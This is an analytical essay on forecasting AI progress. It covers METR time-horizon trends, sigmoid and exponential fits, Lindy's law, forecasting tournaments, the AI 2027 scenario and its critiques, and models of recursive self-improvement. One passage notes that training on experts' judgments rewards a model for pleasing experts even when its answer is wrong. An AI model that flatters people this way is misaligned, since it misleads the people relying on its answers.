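A success rate of 50 percent is too low for most jobs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, calculated that models will succeed 80 percent of the time at today's 50 percent tasks in about 14 months, after two doublings of the time horizon at seven months each. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same two doublings take about seven months.

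Kwa and colleagues reply that the two horizons grow at almost the same rate. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. They infer that the choice of threshold changes the dates but not the trend.

Some later data fitted this less well. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 was far above the trend at a 50 percent success rate but close to a straight line through earlier models at 80 percent. One commenter reported that METR staff thought measurement noise had inflated the 50 percent figure. The test has few long tasks, so a handful of lucky successes can raise that figure considerably.

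Horizons are far shorter at much higher reliability. For the model in the table above with a 50% horizon of two hours, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish such figures because they depend heavily on a few very short tasks and on any faults in those tasks. It expects a similar trend at high reliability, which is plausible but untested.

Errors that compound over many steps explain part of the gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons. If a model ran the same small risk of failure in every minute of a task, its 50% horizon would be about three times as long as its 80% horizon. The measured 50% horizon is four to six times as long, probably because tasks of the same length differ so much in how hard they are for AI.

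How much reliability people need depends on the consequences of failure. A programmer can run a test suite on an AI's code and throw the code away if it fails, so an AI that succeeds half the time can save a lot of work. Such an AI is much less useful if mistakes are damaging or hard to notice.

### Clean tasks and other fields

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that marks the result. Most jobs have neither. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. However, success on the messier half had risen at a similar rate to success on the cleaner half, with no sign of a plateau.

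This is a good answer to the claim that AI has not improved at messy work, but even the messier tasks in the suite had automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real work often also involves other people and high standards of reliability. METR later found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the related complaint that extrapolated METR horizons are dozens of times longer than those OpenAI and Google have measured on their own staff's work.

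METR reports similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, but they start from very different levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A single time horizon such as "16 hours" therefore applies to the fields that METR tests, and could be far too high or too low elsewhere.

In some fields the measure hardly works, because how long a task takes people is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. A one-hour horizon means little if a model is about as likely to fail at a five-minute task as at one that takes all day. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR ran into this problem with video understanding, and that Mertens and colleagues found only a weak relation between human time and AI success across a broad range of labour-market tasks.

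The acceleration since 2024 may also apply to a narrower range of tasks than the long-run trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If so, the 3.6-month doubling time applies to work that companies know how to train AI to do, and using it for research as a whole would give dates that are too early.

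### Tasks that need judgment

METR had begun testing other kinds of work before the November update. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 ahead of release (METR, 2026) included a task called Sunlight, in which the model conducts open-ended research and writes a report. Its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later (METR, 2026) used a collection of conceptual arguments to test the model's reasoning. Both assessments also used a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget. The contest gives quick, clear feedback because a model can time its own attempts, while a philosophical argument has nothing similar to measure.

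The November update included more of this work because it resembles parts of AI research that are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the results, drawing on an article in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

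The models did get better at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being useful. Either way, the best models went from clearly inadequate to marginal in a year. Over the same year, a doubling time of 3.6 months would have multiplied their time horizon on checkable tasks by about ten.

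These results suggest that AI is weaker where feedback is slow or unclear, as one would expect if its recent gains come largely from reinforcement learning. A program can pass its tests within seconds, but a research team may need months to learn that it chose the wrong direction, and even then may disagree about why. Developers could instead train models on experts' judgments, but that is slow and expensive, and it rewards a model for pleasing the experts even when its answer is wrong.

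However, neither test isolates judgment very well. Designing an evaluation that METR would want requires knowing what METR already has and what it lacks, so a capable outsider might also fail. If the standard for philosophical arguments is what human raters think, a model loses marks whenever it disagrees with them, even if it has the better case. Humans may therefore do better partly because they have more context or are more likely to agree with other humans.

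The judgment tasks also have no doubling time. "Clearly below the bar" and "borderline above the bar" are ratings on a scale without units, so nobody can tell from them whether a model will be well above the bar in six months or in five years. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Premise 1 is therefore weakest for choosing what to research, the skill that matters most to the indirect version of the argument. Someone who expects AI to automate its own development soon can point to a year of improvement in that skill, but can't use it to estimate a date.

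## Forecasts that progress would slow, and how they scored

People who doubt that AI will keep improving at this pace often point out that every exponential ends, but few say when. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons and put the turning point, after which growth slows, on 6 June 2025, eight months earlier.

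### A curve with a ceiling

They used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted this formula:

h = γ / (1 + e<sup>−(δ<sub>1</sub>d + δ<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

Here h is the 50% horizon and d is the model's release date. Fitting the curve determines the ceiling γ and the two δs, which set how steep the curve is and when it reaches its turning point. A sigmoid of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at that point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly four hours.

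The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential one of 340, so they typically missed by about 5 and 18 minutes. But measuring error in minutes favours the sigmoid, because METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon. On a logarithmic scale, an error by a factor of two counts the same for a two-second horizon as for a two-hour one. In minutes, it hardly counts for GPT-2 and counts far more for GPT-5, so the sigmoid depends almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair, and that they tested each curve only on the data they had fitted it to.

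They also proposed a reason for a plateau, in a second model that splits ability into two parts:

h = γ<sub>1</sub> × b × (1 + γ<sub>2</sub> × r)

Here b is the base model's ability and r is what reasoning training adds, which is zero for models without such training. Each follows its own sigmoid. Because the parts multiply, growth in one can hide a slowdown in the other. If two components each double every year, their product quadruples every year. When one levels off, the product still doubles every year, and it stops growing only when the other levels off too. Kurzweil had used a similar chain of sigmoids to argue that progress would continue, while Ge and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees another sigmoid will follow. In their fit, base models reached their turning point in November 2024, and reasoning reaches its own in June 2026.

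They called continued exponential growth plausible, said the multiplication needed much more testing, and said they aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. Another breakthrough as large as reasoning would postpone the plateau, and they left others to judge whether to expect one. A later version, *Position*, went to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning with the same main claim.

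### The models that came next

The simple sigmoid was out of date when it appeared, because Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, already had a measured horizon of about five hours in mid-January. That was one noisy result, but in February Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, but raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same percentage brings it only to about six hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours.

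The two-part model needs a later test because it stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Extending a seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about seven hours on that date. Claude Mythos Preview had passed that by May, and horizons kept growing when the model predicted they would level off. METR's long-run exponential was also much too low, giving 11 to 17 hours for late November, depending on the set of tasks.

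The wider point that forecasts are fragile has better support. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that runs up to GPT-5.2, fitted four growth curves, and all of them matched the past data about equally well. The exponential curve projected a one-month horizon in September 2028, and an accelerating curve projected it in November 2027. The curve with a ceiling almost never reached it. A commenter from METR guessed that data from AI models released before 2023 would favour an exponential or something slightly faster, but when the author added those models, the fits were still too similar to tell apart.

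A better test is to fit each curve to part of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI used a test of this kind and found acceleration on three of four measures of ability. The result is evidence that a plateau had not already begun, but it doesn't rule out a later one.

### Lindy's law

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential ends but argues that this doesn't help anyone predict when. He lists forecasters who saw a turning point too early. The Wharton paper is first on his list. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling, and energy forecasters kept expecting the growth of solar power to level off. Three hand-picked failures can't show how often such forecasts fail, but they show that the mistake is easy to repeat.

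Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, so someone who knows the population size and how fast the disease spreads can predict when it will slow. For trends that nobody understands, he uses Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it already has.

The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose it has lasted T years so far, and u is the fraction of its life that has passed. Its whole life is then T/u years. It ends within the next t years if T/u is less than T + t, or in other words if u is greater than T/(T + t). Since u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability is:

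1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is 7. The trend then has a 2/(2 + 7), or 22 percent, chance of ending within two years and a 50 percent chance of ending within seven. He writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median under this formula. The mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. A distribution of the same family with a mean of seven years raises the chance of an end within two years to 1 − (7/9)<sup>2</sup>, or 40 percent.

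The choice of start date matters even more:

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900, Kurzweil's price curve | 126 | 2% | 4% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 | 18% | 36% |
| 2019, METR's oldest model | 7 | 22% | 42% |
| 2024, METR's faster growth | 2 | 50% | 71% |

The last row is awkward for Alexander, because he applies the rule to any change in a trend's shape. If time horizons did start growing faster in 2024, the trend that most people now extrapolate is only about two years old. It could end in a plateau or in another speed-up.

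Lindy's law is a sensible default for the tourist in Alexander's example, who knows only when a geyser last erupted, but people who follow AI know much more. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI computing grows about 2.5-fold a year. Seven more years at that rate would multiply spending by about 600, so the successor to a $20 billion training cluster would cost $12 trillion. Chips, electricity and training data are also limited. When a trend uses up something scarce, as an epidemic does, the longer it has lasted, the closer it may be to its end.

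Better algorithms could take over from spending, especially if AI does more of the research. Alexander knows this, and reports that people who model these inputs expect the current pace of scaling to last another few years. He demands that doubters either present their own model or accept the default. That seems fair to me only if the demand applies to both sides.

If a forecast of superintelligence needs the trend to continue for ten more years, the same formula puts the chance of that at 7/17, or 41 percent.

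### Tournaments and surveys

Anyone can pick out a bad forecast after the event. Tournaments are better evidence because the participants give probabilities in advance for a fixed list of questions. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters", who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that AI went on to achieve:

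| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four errors are large but not independent. The same advance in language models led to all of them, so anyone who didn't foresee it was likely to get all four forecasts wrong.

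The tournament also offers some support for extending trend lines. On the 38 questions with known answers, which covered energy and weapons as well as AI, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extrapolated the current trend. Their median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the algorithm either. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. The questions also extended only about three years ahead.

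An older tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a similar result for benchmarks. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where the true values for 69 resolved questions fell within the ranges forecasters had predicted. Benchmark scores tended to be higher than expected, while computing power and the number of research papers tended to be lower. Economic indicators, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, were slightly lower than expected, but the difference could have been due to chance. Prieto found no bias across the questions as a whole. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly do other work, so they are weak evidence about AI.

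People who already expected fast progress forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Most of them came through the newsletter and social media of the group AI Digest. Half of all the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
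|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

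Forecasters made their worst errors outside the benchmarks, in both directions. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, when many had assumed it would double or triple as before. They also expected far more public concern than there was. These errors and the Metaculus results suggest that forecasts of AI's economic and social effects are less reliable than benchmark forecasts, but not consistently too high or too low. The respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts gives little reason to trust someone's date for superintelligence.

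### Experts who expect a slowdown

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed scientists, economists and people in industry about AI since 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts are far more modest than company heads' claims that superintelligence is imminent.

Experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The median estimate was 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Sceptics on the panel argued that these problems needed deep new concepts, which AI could not produce.

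The 10 percent for 2027 partly reflected the prize's rules. Some panellists pointed out that nobody can receive the prize until at least two years after publication, and thought this made the early dates almost impossible. The wording mattered on Metaculus too. In late 2025, forecasters gave a 38 percent chance of yes on isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), which doesn't require the AI to work alone. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, and its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035.

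LEAP's experts also forecast METR's time horizons, this time at 80 percent reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

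The same experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate. Going from 3.4 to eight hours by some time in 2030 means doubling only every two and a half to three years. The two medians may come from different people, but together they imply that progress will slow sharply in 2027. That forecast may already be wrong. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a sixth to a quarter of its 50% horizon, as for earlier models, it was between about seven and ten hours in November 2026.

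The panel's median date for AGI, among experts who assume it arrives this century, is 2050. LEAP counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Nobody can score that forecast yet, and the panel's errors in forecasting benchmark scores are only weak evidence against it, because an expert can expect high scores and still think the benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

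Even people who follow the curve closely have guessed low. In January, Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, forecast that the curve would end the year at 24 hours. METR's trend implied slightly under 20, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. She abandoned that forecast in March and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. METR had measured Opus 4.6 at only half her January forecast, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and ten months remained. METR's November result was about 40 hours, well above her first forecast and well below her second.

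Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) after GPT-5 came out. It lowered the odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, partly because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. Redwood's later *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Opus 4.5 was well above expectations, and that Opus 4.6 was above them again.

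### Airspeed, hydrogen and driverless cars

Extrapolation has failed badly in other technologies. Airspeed records rose for decades as engineers replaced propellers with jets and then improved the jets. Astral Codex Ten notes that the record then stuck at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, set by an American SR-71 spy plane in 1976. Someone applying Lindy's law that year, 73 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, would have put the chance of the trend ending within two years at less than 3 percent. They could have made a better forecast by working out how fast existing engines could go, or by asking who would pay for the next kind.

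Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI but overestimated green technology, so their low forecasts for AI did not come from a general habit of underestimating technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

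The early timetables for driverless cars were a different kind of failure, because they did not extend any measured trend in how safely the cars drove. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and by the end of 2020 it had none. A good demonstration is little evidence of when a car will stop making its last errors. Even safe cars spread slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a panel member says AI's abilities build up faster than they are put to use, like a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another.

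None of these constraints has slowed progress on AI benchmarks so far. Developers can test a new model within hours and copy it at little cost, and investors have kept paying for the next one. The money could run out, as it did for faster aircraft, but the fivefold growth in revenue during 2025 is the best sign that this had not begun to happen. Regulators and construction times will probably slow many uses of AI in the physical world. They are much less of an obstacle to a company that wants to use its own models for AI research, although it still has to build data centres and find the electricity to run them.

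## AI 2027 and forecasts in which AI speeds up its own progress

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional American company hands more and more of its research to its own models and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. The scenario became the best-known example of the indirect version of the argument, in which the curve has to hold only until AI can do AI research, after which a feedback loop drives further progress.

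### From coder to superintelligence

The scenario has four milestones. For each, the group estimated a progress multiplier, which is the speed of AI research with AI's help divided by its speed with human researchers alone. The group also estimated how many years human researchers alone would need to reach it from the previous milestone.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier | Years for humans alone |
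|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 4 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 19 |
| Superintelligence in every field | December 2027 | 2,000 | 95 |

By these estimates, people alone would need 118 years to get from the first milestone to the last. In the scenario, the work takes nine months because the multiplier keeps rising. In the final step, it climbs from 250 to 2,000, and 95 years of research take one month, about 1,100 times the human pace. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the full 118 years of work would take about 24 years. The last three rows rest on the forecasters' judgment, and no measured trend supports them.

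The time horizon curve dates only the first milestone, the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that does the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5 percent of its computing budget. The AI does not have to choose which experiments to run.

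Jurkovic and Lifland started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half on METR's tasks. Lifland thought it would need a horizon of ten years, because he allowed more for the difference between those tasks and real work. Each gave a 40% to 50% chance to exponential growth and nearly as much to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

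| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Wait if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's stricter requirement adds 28 months on the exponential curve but only eight on the superexponential one. The model then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and shortens the total time because AI helps with research in the meantime.

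This model gave both forecasters a median of 2027. After they accounted for factors outside the model, such as geopolitics, Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, so the year in the title was plausible to them but earlier than they expected. The group had mostly finished writing the scenario before METR published its chart. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* responds to the charge that the group relies on lines on graphs by saying that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start".

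### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

Suppose that the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. The second then takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24. The first n doublings together take:

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.9<sup>n−1</sup>) = 40 × (1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>) months

As n grows, 0.9<sup>n</sup> shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 40 months but never passes it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 months. The table starts from a horizon of 15 minutes.

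| Doublings | Months so far | Length of the latest doubling | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.4 | 2.6 months | 8 hours |
| 10 | 26.1 | 1.5 months | 256 hours |
| 20 | 35.1 | 16 days | 131 working years |
| 50 | 39.8 | 17 hours | 140 billion working years |

With a constant doubling time of 4 months, the horizon after 40 months would be only 256 hours.

The sum is correct, but it assumes that doublings keep getting shorter, so it can't show whether AI progress will follow that pattern. Any fixed percentage reduction gives a finite total, equal to the first doubling time divided by that percentage. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 5 percent less time than the one before, the total is 80 months. At 20 percent, it is 20 months.

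Developers would also have less and less time for each doubling. By the fiftieth, they would have 17 hours to build an AI with twice the horizon of the last one. Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. As long as each new generation needs a training run of weeks or months, progress has to fall behind the curve well before month 40.

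An infinite time horizon would be a smaller advance than it sounds. If an AI runs the same risk of making a task-ruining mistake in every hour of work, its 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by that risk. A risk of 4 percent an hour gives a horizon of about 17 hours, 1 percent gives 69 hours, and zero gives an infinite horizon. The horizon can therefore rise steeply while the AI only goes from fairly reliable to very reliable.

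### The dispute over the model

The most detailed critique of the forecast came in June 2025 from a pseudonymous computational physicist. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) points out that the starting horizon doesn't affect when the superexponential curve becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve always becomes infinite 45 months from the start. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years, the model would predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

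A Reddit user tried something similar with the full model, replacing the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035. The criticism therefore holds for the superexponential curve, which produced many of the early dates, but is too strong for the model as a whole, because the starting point still mattered on the exponential curve.

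Lifland and Jurkovic also allowed for no uncertainty in the 10 percent. To show how much the choice of curve matters, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

When run backwards, the model also implied that AI's help made AI progress 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of that speedup was 3 to 30 percent.

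The group traced this mismatch to a bug. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) reports that fixing it moved the median date about nine months later. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. No development in AI justified a change of more than two years, so the original date was far less secure than the detailed simulation made it look.

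The group kept the superexponential curve and now thinks it should have given it more weight. It argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and that an exponential curve never reaches infinity. It also argues that very long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do, so an AI that can manage a thousand-year project needs to learn little more to manage a two-thousand-year one.

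The first argument assumes that such an AI will arrive. If it does, the curve must steepen at some point, but this could happen at a horizon of a day or a decade, and the curve could steepen quickly or slowly. titotal suspects that the opposite of the second argument is true at the task lengths that matter. An amateur following tutorials might manage a week-long programming job, but a year-long one takes somebody with long experience, and AI developers have fewer examples of such work to train on.

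Later measurements have not shown whether the superexponential or the exponential curve is more accurate. In May 2026, 14 months after the starting point of March 2025, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 3.6 doublings above the starting point. The superexponential curve reaches that level after 14 months and the exponential curve after 16. But a two-month difference is too small to decide between them, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

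The two sides also disagree about whether a weak model is useful. The physicist would rather have no dated forecast than a shaky one, and recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that people can't avoid forecasting. Someone who starts law school is betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless, whether or not they estimate the probability. That is a good reason to estimate it, but a simple guess with a wide range might help the student as much as a simulation with a dozen inputs.

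### The grading and the revised dates

In early 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, but most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. If everything after April 2025 happened at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive in about May 2029.

By then the group had built a new forecasting model with a new first milestone, the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. About three months later, they had moved their medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they had switched to METR's new set of tasks and the latest AI models had led them to raise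 their estimate of how fast time horizons were growing.

Other modellers get later dates from similar assumptions. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR simplified the group's model to eight adjustable numbers. According to METR's *Notes*, this version predicts that 99 percent of AI research and development will be automated in about 2032. Part of the gap arises because this milestone is more demanding than an automated coder.

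### When a feedback loop sustains itself

An automated coder speeds up research once, but an intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether better software alone could cause this on a fixed stock of chips.

The answer depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the research makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, doubling efficiency takes four times as much research.

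Suppose AI does all the research. Each doubling of software efficiency then lets the same chips do twice as much research per month, but the next doubling needs 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the last. If r is 1, the research needed also doubles, so each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last. If r is above 1, the research needed grows by less than a factor of two, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

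| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

If r is about 1.18, each doubling of software efficiency takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Time horizon doublings shorten at the same rate in the superexponential curve of *AI 2027*, but nobody knows how many doublings of software efficiency it takes to double a time horizon.

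To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. They concluded that software has probably improved faster, which would put r above 1. If so, the first AI able to automate its own development could lead to dramatically better AI within months, even without new chips. They also expect a burst of speed whatever r is, because a company could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, but r determines whether that burst builds or fades.

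The estimate of r is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year. They cite one estimate that software efficiency also triples each year, which makes r equal to 1, and another that it grows tenfold each year, which makes r about 2.1.

Fast progress alone is not evidence of such a loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. More productive research can speed up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies itself. Companies that learn from each other's improvements can form a self-amplifying system even if no single company would do so alone.

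### Experiments and low-hanging fruit

An automated researcher still has to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of models about 10 percent. If extra researchers can't substitute for experiments, a company that multiplies its researchers by a hundred but keeps the same chips will gain little.

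This also casts doubt on the estimates of r. In the past, the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together. Comparing software progress with the number of researchers alone may therefore credit researchers with gains that came from more chips, and those gains would not continue if the number of chips stayed fixed.

The historical record does not show how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 with two versions of an economic model. Extra labour could readily replace computing power in one version, but not in the other, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the largest models. Ten years of data from four companies are too little to choose between the two versions.

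Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them each year. This helps with ideas that researchers can test on small models, but it helps less with ideas whose value shows only in full-size models, because those models have been growing too.

The other objection is that ideas get harder to find, but r already accounts for this. A low r means that each doubling needs much more research than the one before. Economists have found that in other industries, as with Moore's law, research effort must keep growing to maintain a steady rate of improvement. That finding alone doesn't rule out an explosion because, unlike most products, AI could supply the extra research effort itself. The objection works only if r is below 1, or will fall below 1 once AI has made the easy discoveries.

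*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to orchard robots that have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. A burst of discoveries could therefore end once the easy ones have been made. Cunningham and colleagues give another reason to expect a burst to end. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces the cost of that part to nothing, training becomes only twice as efficient, and progress then depends on the part that still needs people.

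Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects friction of this kind throughout the process. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that each round of self-improvement loses some of its gains, which keeps progress closer to linear than explosive.

### How strong the loop is now

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI was to a self-sustaining loop. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if those 6.5 points raise research effort by a factor of 2.7, or about 15 percent per point.

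The researchers estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that the company's AI made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI. A fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points is 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. The researchers also thought the engineers' answer was very likely too high.

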